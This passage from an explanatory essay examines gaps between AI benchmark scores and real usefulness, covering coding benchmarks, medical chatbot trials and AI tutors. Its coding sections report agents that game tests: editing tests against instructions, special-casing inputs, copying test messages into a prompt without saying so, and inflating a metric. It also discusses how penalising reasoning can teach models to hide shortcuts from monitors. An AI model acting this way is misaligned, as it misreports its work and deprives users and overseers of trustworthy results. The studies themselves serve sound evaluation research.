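METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject. This seemed safe because it checked 27 issues and found only one where a valid fix failed the tests. OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, found such errors far more often when it examined the tasks that models tended to fail. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

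OpenAI engineers audited 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool show the types of a program's variables. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, the name the original programmer chose, so a working solution fails if its function has a different name.

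In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the task description. One original patch had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.

If 59.4% of 138 tasks are faulty, then about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, and the record at the time was already 80.9%. Further progress would have depended largely on guessing what the tests contained.

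Some models could meet unstated test requirements from memory instead of guessing. The tasks come from public projects whose code and release notes are widely available, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce parts of some task descriptions or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not ask for. The model's reasoning trace included the fact that the project had added such a parameter around that version. Equally good code from a model that did not remember the name would get no credit.

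OpenAI at first recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. The leading score on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew the recommendation after another audit estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. Many had the same faults as before. Others had tests that checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Human reviewers found this problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

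The errors arise because benchmarks judge every patch with tests that a programmer wrote to confirm that their own patch works. Judging any possible patch requires tests that accept every good solution and reject every bad one. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write benchmarks specifically for testing models.

### Putting a maintainer's standards into the score

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark of this kind. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote its 150 tasks, based on 36 projects that they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer also wrote a *rubric*, a list of criteria for grading the patch. A patch that fails any of the criteria designated as *blockers* scores zero. The other criteria, which cover matters such as style and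 readability, each carry a weight in the score.

The grading combines several methods:

- Ordinary tests check what the code does. On complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names, which deals with the `get_annotation` problem.
- The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, since a test that passes there can't detect the fault.
- Limits on the files and number of lines changed catch patches that do too much.
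- A language model reads the patch and grades qualities such as fit with the project's conventions.

One task is to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints all of a program's warnings. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8, the highest scorer in June 2026, consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the error stream, where programs report problems. The user sees the same text. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of a long warning would go to the file, and the rest would still appear on screen. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero. A more relaxed maintainer might have merged it and fixed it afterwards.

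Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more projects than the previous version, includes 43% more blocking criteria and generally requires larger changes. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one place and the same bug occurs in related code, the agent should fix both. The results for five of the models show how much their scores differ on the new version.

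| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3 is 10 points on the earlier version and 28 on the new one. Cognition changed both the standards and the size of the tasks, so the results don't show which change is harder for the weaker models.

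Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%. The score includes partial credit, so it is not the share of patches that a maintainer would merge. A patch that clears every blocker but misses half of the weighted criteria counts as 0.5, so at least 45.5% of the model's patches must have cleared the blockers, and probably more. Maintainers also don't read each patch. They wrote the rubrics based on what they expected to care about, and a language model applies some of the criteria. FrontierCode is therefore still a proxy, though it covers much more of what a project needs. To find gaps in it, the people who wrote the tasks tried to earn passing scores with deliberately bad solutions, and Lu and colleagues asked Devin to do the same.

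### Tests that no correct program can pass

The agents in METR's studies could not see the tests, so they had little opportunity to game them. In everyday programming, the tests are often in the same project, where an agent can read and even edit them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents exploit this access.

An ordinary test score doesn't show whether an agent passed honestly or gamed the test. To address this, Zhong and colleagues altered the tests to contradict the written specification. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a given range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with k = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the altered test passes only if the function returns three. An agent that follows the specification must fail this test, so the ideal score is 0%, and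 any pass shows that the agent did something other than what the user asked.

In the *one-off* version of each task, one test has a wrong expected value. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds one with a wrong value, so the tests also contradict each other. In the main experiments, agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found any inconsistent with the specification. They had several chances to submit, with feedback on the tests they had failed.

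GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks built from SWE-bench Verified. Following the tests over the description might be defensible in these tasks, because tests are sometimes more up to date. That defence doesn't work in the conflicting tasks, where the tests contradict each other. GPT-5 passed 54% of those, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Gaming was much rarer on short, self-contained problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

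The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite the instruction not to. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, such as recognising a test's inputs and returning the expected result. In one task, GPT-5 created an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. A user who looked only at the test results would think the job was finished, even though the program had become less reliable.

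Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce gaming:

- **Clearer instructions.** On short conflicting problems, strict instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the more realistic SWE-bench tasks, the reduction was only from 66% to 54%.
- **Restricted access.** Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting them read the tests without editing them restored the ordinary performance and blocked one method of gaming, though not the others.
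- **A way to stop.** When agents could flag a faulty task for a person and end the attempt, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

The option to stop resembles an "I don't know" answer to a factual question. Ordinary coding benchmarks give no credit for stopping, but Zhong and colleagues report that the option reduced performance on the unaltered tasks relatively little. Repeated attempts, by contrast, raised both the average pass rate on ordinary tasks, from 80% to 83%, and the gaming rate on conflicting ones, from 33% to 38%, perhaps because agents that had failed honestly were more inclined to try something else.

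### Gaming during ordinary requests

ImpossibleBench gives agents tasks that they can't complete honestly, but agents also game tests when an honest solution is available. One developer recreated a request from his own work. The user has a spam filter, made from a language model with a few example messages in its prompt, that is right about 75% of the time. He shares his test messages and asks the assistant for about ten new and different examples to improve the filter. Copying the test messages into the prompt would raise the score without making the filter better at recognising other spam.

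Over 20 runs each, Qwen3-coder copied test messages in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models disclosed the copying in only two of those 26 replies. The experiment is small and the models were not the newest, but GPT-5's result is interesting given its 76% on the one-off tasks. A model's tendency to game a metric evidently depends a lot on the situation.

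Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally gamed the tests more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Even a low rate of gaming matters to someone who delegates a lot of work. If an agent games 5% of its tasks, a user who gives it a hundred should expect about five cases.

Sometimes an agent exploits a measure without breaking any instruction. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that spent twelve weeks improving book recommendation software at Amazon. One agent worked on a system that sorted books into groups and subgroups, and the main score measured how similar the books in each group were. The agent could not edit the evaluation code, but it found that it could raise the score by creating more and smaller groups, until many of the deepest ones contained a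 single book. A group of one counts as perfectly similar, but it doesn't help a customer who wants to browse.

Chandran and colleagues call this *metric fixation*. They then limited how finely the system could divide the books and added a measure of whether the groups were usable. In 15 runs, the agent never met the targets for similarity, genre and group size together, so the targets conflicted in a way the original score had not shown. An instruction not to cheat would have done little, because the agent had improved exactly the number it was given. The engineers had to notice that the result was useless and change what they measured.

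### Where a penalty for shortcuts should fall

Developers can also try to discourage shortcuts by penalising them during training. But if the penalty also applies to the model's written reasoning, the model may learn to mention shortcuts less often without taking fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues raised this kind of risk when they discussed putting pressure on a model's reasoning.

Someone who counted only the shortcuts the model openly discussed would then think the penalty was working well, even though the reasoning had become a less reliable record of what the model did. This would be another example of Goodhart's law, because the reasoning is useful evidence of shortcuts until training starts rewarding the model for how its reasoning looks.

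Developers can more safely score only an agent's work, not its reasoning. If the reasoning shows the agent planning to special-case a test, the developer can repair the test or give the agent credit for reporting a task it can't complete. Penalising the agent for revealing the plan would only remove the evidence that the test needs fixing.

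## Medical chatbots that do well alone but do not help people decide

Unlike a coding agent, which can often finish a job by itself, a medical chatbot depends on its user to describe the symptoms, understand the reply and decide what to do. A test that scores only the chatbot's answer does not measure how well the user does these things.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for chatbots that advise patients, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of these users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to seek professional care.

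In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots improve such decisions. They ran a randomised trial with 1,298 participants in the UK and preregistered it, recording the design and main analysis before collecting the data.

### Ten scenarios and two questions

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about fairly common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema with friends. Each scenario also described the patient's daily life and medical history, so participants had to work out which details were relevant.

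Participants imagined that they were the patient and answered two questions. First, they chose the service they needed: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors had agreed on the best choice for each scenario. Second, participants listed every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice. Four other doctors had drawn up the lists of acceptable conditions, and an answer counted as correct if it named at least one.

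The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each chatted with one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website, especially the National Health Service (NHS) site. Most people did two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions directly.

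| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using these models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | At most about 48% | No significant difference from chatbot users |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which is the source of the 48% estimate. Participants across all four groups chose the right service 43% of the time on average, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every group tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

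Later papers tend to quote the first column, which shows a very large gap between the models and their users. That column may overstate the gap, because the scoring did not penalise wrong suggestions. This gives a model that lists many possibilities an advantage over a person who names one or two.

The second column is closer to adequate help, because someone with bleeding around the brain who goes to hospital suspecting meningitis has made the right decision for the wrong reason. But the models alone chose the best service only 56% of the time on average, so many users would have received poor advice even if they had communicated perfectly. Llama 3 did not do significantly better alone than its users did. In *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025) reviewed earlier studies and also found a modest advantage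 for language models, which chose the right level of care in 58% to 76% of cases, compared with 47% to 62% for laypeople.

Bean and colleagues don't establish why the control group was better at naming conditions. One possibility is that an NHS page on gallstones lists all the usual symptoms, so readers can compare them with their own. A chatbot may respond only to the symptoms a user thought to mention.

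### Where the help was lost

The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points by the time the chatbot made its suggestions, and by at least another 34 between those suggestions and the final answer.

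To find out why, the researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In one conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

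Two people with the headache scenario told GPT-4o they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which was correct. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, since the messages were very similar. However, only the second person mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would probably have asked the first person about it.

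The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a minor detail in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two other conversations, the model began with a correct suggestion but added incorrect ones when the user gave more details. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

A good suggestion didn't help much if the user couldn't recognise it. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant was swayed because "the AI seemed pretty confident". Someone who copied down every suggestion would have scored about 69%, twice the typical user's score, but would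 still not have known which condition to worry about.

Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in 73% of its conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4o, yet its users named slightly fewer relevant conditions than GPT-4o's users did. These differences are too small to rank the models reliably, but they provide no evidence that mentioning a relevant condition more often led to better answers from users.

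Kopka, Wang and colleagues (*Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, 2025) found a similar division of labour when they interviewed people who used symptom apps and language models. The users relied on the technology to gather and analyse information, but they put the information together and made the final decision themselves. Most of Bean and colleagues' participants needed help with those last two steps.

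### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often test a model's medical knowledge with MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, which have a pass mark of about 60%. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios and found that each model's score was largely uncorrelated with the results of the people who used it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly in the matching scenario.

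Some of the exam scores are based on very few questions (six on tinnitus and ten on bleeding around the brain), so random variation would weaken any correlation. Still, a developer could not have used these scores to predict which scenarios would cause trouble.

A seemingly more realistic test replaces the human user with a language model. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to act as if it had no medical knowledge, invent no symptoms and use simple language. It read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time and chose the best service 57% of the time, much better than the human participants did.

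The simulated patients' choices also varied much less than those of real people given the same scenario. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right service or all ten chose the wrong one.

A simulation that was too optimistic could still be useful if it showed which scenarios were hardest. It did this only weakly for the choice of service. When the simulated score for GPT-4o was 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, the human score was about 10 points higher on average, and the relationship was weaker still for Command R+. Bean and colleagues found no relationship for naming conditions. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, so the experiment doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

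The simulated patients may have done well because language models are good at summarising text. Even when told to act like a layperson, a model might mention that the headache was sudden. Better simulations are possible, but someone would have to compare them with real people before relying on them for testing or training.

Researchers still use the method. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluates a tool for deciding how urgently emergency patients need care. In part of the evaluation, GPT-5.2 serves as the tool, the simulated patient and the judge, though the paper also includes ratings by people. When one model plays all three roles, the patient may describe its symptoms in a way that is unusually easy for the tool to interpret, and the judge may miss the same things the tool misses.

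### Would newer models help people more?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so none of the models they tested is close to the current frontier. They expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether users would benefit or the gap would just widen. Several 2026 studies address parts of this question, but none of those described here repeats the trial with newer models.

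A more capable model could recover some of the lost help by asking better questions, as doctors do. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, doctors reached the finally accepted diagnosis after only reading the referral letter and taking a history. In an example from *CARE-Bench*, the user's first message is unclear. The user might later report weakness on one side of the body, which calls for emergency care, or a skipped meal and a quick recovery, which calls for very little. A long reply covering both possibilities would contain the correct advice but leave the user to find it, so one or two questions would be more useful.

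*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of such questions with 13,917 people, who used the Fitbit app to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Participants later reported any diagnosis they had received from a professional, and clinicians checked whether it matched one of the chatbot's top five suggestions.

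The versions of the chatbot that interviewed the user were about 28% more accurate on average than the version the user led. It made no significant difference whether the chatbot followed the standard questions doctors learn or chose its own. Clinicians who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, but they could not ask questions themselves.

This is good evidence that interviewing helps a chatbot get the information it needs. However, Breda and colleagues measured the chatbot's diagnosis, not what its users decided to do. A list of five possibilities could make that decision harder, since Bean and colleagues' participants chose badly between two or three. The comparison also depends on the minority of participants who reported a professional diagnosis.

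Microsoft's latest study has a similar limitation. In October 2026 the company published results in *Science* for MAI-DxO, a system that works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

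These results are impressive, and the system had to seek out information instead of receiving the whole case at once. But no real patient had to describe a headache in their own words or decide whether to go to hospital. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients and that Microsoft plans a hospital study. In Bean and colleagues' trial, GPT-4o was already right about the conditions 95% of the time, so a better diagnosis alone would have made little difference to its users.

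Another study in *Science*, from April 2026, used real emergency cases. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and care decisions. In one case, it correctly suspected from a patient's medical records that a history of lupus explained the symptoms. Professionals had already collected and recorded that information, which Bean and colleagues' participants had to do themselves.

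*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some apparent failures by consumer chatbots come from how researchers pose the questions. An exam format may therefore underestimate a model as well as overestimate it. But this study had no human participants either, so it can't show whether people would act on better advice.

### When the user is a doctor

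Bean and colleagues cite two early studies in which AI did not improve doctors' performance, even though medical training should help with both describing a case and judging the reply. In a 2024 randomised trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, access to a language model did not improve physicians' clinical reasoning. In the other study, radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did alone.

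More recent results are often better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. On one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model and none of the others got it right. But *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* still describes the evidence on practising clinicians as limited and mixed.

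An average improvement can also hide new mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

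The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with 37 improving and only one getting worse. Out of 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The benefit is clear, although some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the question again, since every physician answered alone first.

The citations had a strong influence on when physicians changed their minds.

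| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when no citation seemed to support it, but when one did, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Paying attention to citations was reasonable, because CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 66% of the others. But a wrong answer with a plausible source can mislead people in a similar way to the later solutions from Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover, though nobody trained CORA to deceive.

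The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have been more convincing in other ways. An experiment that showed people the same wrong answer with and without a citation would settle whether the citation itself makes the answer more convincing.

CORA was right on about 88% of the questions that three physicians rated, so the physicians with its help were still slightly less accurate than CORA alone. Members of the public in Bean and colleagues' trial were much further behind their chatbots. The physicians had an easier task because they and CORA received the same complete question, with a few answer options. They only had to weigh the advice, whereas the public also had to describe the problem.

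### Testing with real users before release

Bean and colleagues say medical chatbots should interview the user as a doctor would, communicate their suggestions so that people can choose between them, and respond more consistently to small changes in wording. The researchers mainly recommend that developers test chatbots with people before releasing them to the public, and that policymakers and regulators take such tests into account. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), Adam Mahdi, who helped to lead the study, compares this testing to the clinical trials required for new medicines and calls for tests with diverse users.

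The researchers propose testing chatbots first with written scenarios, which put nobody at risk, and then in more realistic conditions if the chatbots succeed. But participants working from scenarios were not frightened or in pain, and they could not notice a symptom that the text left out. A real patient might try harder to get a good answer, or might be too distressed to describe the problem clearly.

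Google has begun testing a medical chatbot in a clinic. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study resembles an early safety trial of a medicine. It had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot helped patients make better decisions.

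Such testing doesn't have to be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £3,000 in total, and collected the data in less than eight weeks. The doctors' and researchers' time would add to this, but the cost is small for a company that already serves millions of users. The study was published more than a year later, by which time newer models were available. A developer that ran the trial before release would get the results in time to change the product.

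A single test may still miss how people's behaviour changes with practice. Bean and colleagues' participants did at most two scenarios each, whereas regular users might learn what to tell a chatbot or come to trust it too much. In *Evaluating algorithm-assisted human decision-making over repeated algorithm exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose trials in which some people have the tool throughout, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at different times. Researchers could then measure whether the tool becomes more useful with experience, and whether people who lose it make worse decisions than people who never had it.

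## Tutors that supply the right answer

A student usually needs to be able to work out the answer alone next time, unlike a patient who gets good advice from a chatbot. Someone who asks an assistant for help with algebra homework will eventually sit an exam without it, so a correct solution is adequate help only if it leaves them better able to solve other problems. The assistant's accuracy doesn't measure this, and neither does the homework mark if the assistant did some of the homework.

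### Better practice, worse test results

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment on this, which involved nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. One group practised maths problems with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, another with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a control group without AI. All three then took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the main figures comparing each AI group with the control group.

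| Group | Practice problems solved | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Tutor that gave hints | 127% more | About the same |

If a typical student in the control group solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, a typical student with the plain chatbot would have solved about 15 and scored 50. A typical student with the tutor would have solved about 23 and scored about 60.

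A teacher who saw only the practice results would have thought both tools were a great success. This looks like the causal variant of Goodhart's law. Students who understand a topic normally solve more practice problems, but an assistant can raise the number they solve without improving their understanding. The tutor's students more than doubled their practice results but did almost no better on the test, so the hints seem to have prevented harm without helping students learn more.

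Bastani and colleagues think students used the plain chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. That is plausible, but the tutor version may have done less harm partly because its help was more accurate, as well as because it withheld answers. GPT-4 got many of the problems wrong, and the tutor's prompt included the correct solutions.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a milder case, in a course on mathematical proofs. It compares 75 students who had early access to an AI support system with 78 who got it later. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points after adjusting for previous homework. On a midterm without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5, a difference that was not statistically significant.

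Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI in a learning session gained about a quarter more on a test than students who could not, although the advantage later faded and AI access made rule-breaking on the first test more likely. The average gain across 14 other studies was 0.19 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely students' scores vary. A gain of that size would move a student in the middle of the class past about 8% of the other students. The Turkish result therefore shows a risk of one kind of use rather than the typical effect of chatbots on learning.

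### Three trials in ordinary classes

Three larger trials reported in 2026 tested AI tutors over a longer period, with strikingly different results.

In *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), Google's LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI tested Guided Learning, a Gemini feature that leads students through a topic with questions. They randomly assigned 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone either to use it in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual. Teachers planned each lesson, introduced its aims, had students work in pairs with Gemini and then led a class discussion.

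Over two school years, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied middle-school pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths. Randomly chosen year groups used the practice website Khan Academy, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, in their daily remedial sessions. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, but pupils had to click to open it for most of the trial.

*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, examines an assistant that the University of Maryland built on GPT-4o. Instructors selected the course materials it drew on and could set it to guide students towards an answer, but by default it answered directly.

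| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 pupils in grades 7 and 8 | Remedial maths pupils in 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Tutor's usual behaviour | Asks questions | Withholds answers, gives hints | Answers directly |
| Place in the course | Part of teacher-led lessons | Optional help during required practice | Optional help on the course website |
| Use | 69% reached 12 hours | Median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | About 15% tried it |
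| Outcome measured | Independent maths test | District maths test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | −0.37 SD |

These effects would move a student from the middle of the class up to about the 60th percentile in Sierra Leone or the 53rd in Tennessee, or down to about the 36th in Maryland. Google's team equates its result with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, but that benchmark reflects how slowly scores usually rise in low- and middle-income countries. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. The Maryland figure covers only sections of the same course. Across all the courses, the fall was 0.29 SD, with weaker evidence.

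### Why the results may differ

Both school tutors avoided giving answers, so that alone can't explain why one trial found a much larger gain. A more likely reason is how much pupils used them. In Sierra Leone, the tutor was part of the lesson, and classes averaged about 15 hours with it. In Tennessee, 96% of pupils tried Khanmigo, but the median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the exercises where they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

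Oreopoulos and Low doubt that the AI explains much of the Tennessee gain. Pupils gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, within the range that another study found for Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, but how often pupils wrote to it did not detectably change, so making a tutor easier to reach apparently doesn't help much if pupils don't want to talk to it.

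The comparison groups also differed. Many control pupils in Tennessee used other maths software, whereas those in Sierra Leone had standard lessons in a country where qualified teachers are scarce. The Sierra Leone trial can't separate the effect of Gemini from that of working in pairs on a tablet or computer, and Google's team describes the approach as more than a technological fix.

Maryland's result is harder to interpret. The education researcher Brendan Bartanen points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026) that very few students used the assistant, and 40% of those who did had only one session. If 15% of students used it and it affected only them, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 SD to lower the average by 0.37 SD. A drop that large would take a student from the middle of the class to roughly the bottom 1%.

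The assistant's answers therefore can't plausibly account for the whole fall. Offering an official AI tool may have changed how other students worked, for instance by encouraging them to use ChatGPT. The fall could also be due to chance, because the trial randomised only 30 instructors and final grades can depend on how each one marks. Students in the AI group also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments (down 0.90 SD), but so few users can't explain that drop either, because it is too large.

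The trial was also not really a test of tutoring, since only two instructors had the assistant in its guiding mode at the end of term. *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the university is holding off on a wider release. That seems sensible, even though the trial provides little evidence about how direct answers affect learning.

University students can benefit from AI when it has a clear purpose in the course. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors built tools for problems they had noticed in their own classes, such as a lack of guided practice outside teaching hours. Results on supervised exams rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level. Most of the classes were in applied science and technology, and the trial was too small to show which tools worked best.

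Teachers also chose the problems in a study of Goblins, an AI maths tutor, with 6,000 middle-school pupils in Arizona. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that half of the pupils solved at least two problems a week, and that this half scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used the tutor less or not at all. The study was not randomised, so the regular users may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

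### The correct answer trap

A tutor also has to notice what a pupil has misunderstood, and a right answer can hide a mistake. Suppose a program asks for the area of a square with 4 cm sides. A pupil who confuses area with perimeter adds the four sides and types 16. The area is also 16 square centimetres, so a program that checks only the number marks the answer correct. The pupil now has a reason to trust the method, which will give 20 instead of 25 for a square with 5 cm sides.

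In May 2026, researchers who had analysed pupils' responses on the maths platform Eedi reported that AI systems are more likely to miss a misconception when flawed reasoning leads to the right answer. They named this problem the *correct answer trap*. T5, an older language model that the researchers had trained for the task, detected 57% of the misconceptions, and a frontier model detected 84%.

Even the better system raised about four false alarms for every misconception it found. If 25 of 1,000 correct answers concealed a misconception, the system would find 21 of the 25 and also flag 84 pupils whose reasoning was sound. A teacher would have to read 105 explanations to find those 21 misconceptions. The researchers conclude that such a system can't practically screen a class on its own.

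The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. Being sent back to an earlier lesson by mistake would annoy a pupil, but answering one more question takes a minute. In an exchange that Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase, a pupil correctly gives an angle as 60 degrees and Khanmigo asks how they worked it out. The pupil explains that all the other options were larger than 90 degrees. This is sensible reasoning, but it wouldn't help the pupil find an angle without options to choose from.

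Better questions could prevent some of these mistakes. Two types of question accounted for 71% of the missed misconceptions on Eedi, and in both, flawed reasoning happened to produce the right number. A question about a 5 cm square would expose the confusion between area and perimeter without any AI, because the area is 25 cm² and the perimeter is 20 cm.

A tutor's own explanations can have the same fault as the small Gemma model's muddled count of Lily's and Amy's friends. RLVR alone gives a tutor no incentive to explain a method that a pupil could safely copy.

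### What students ask for

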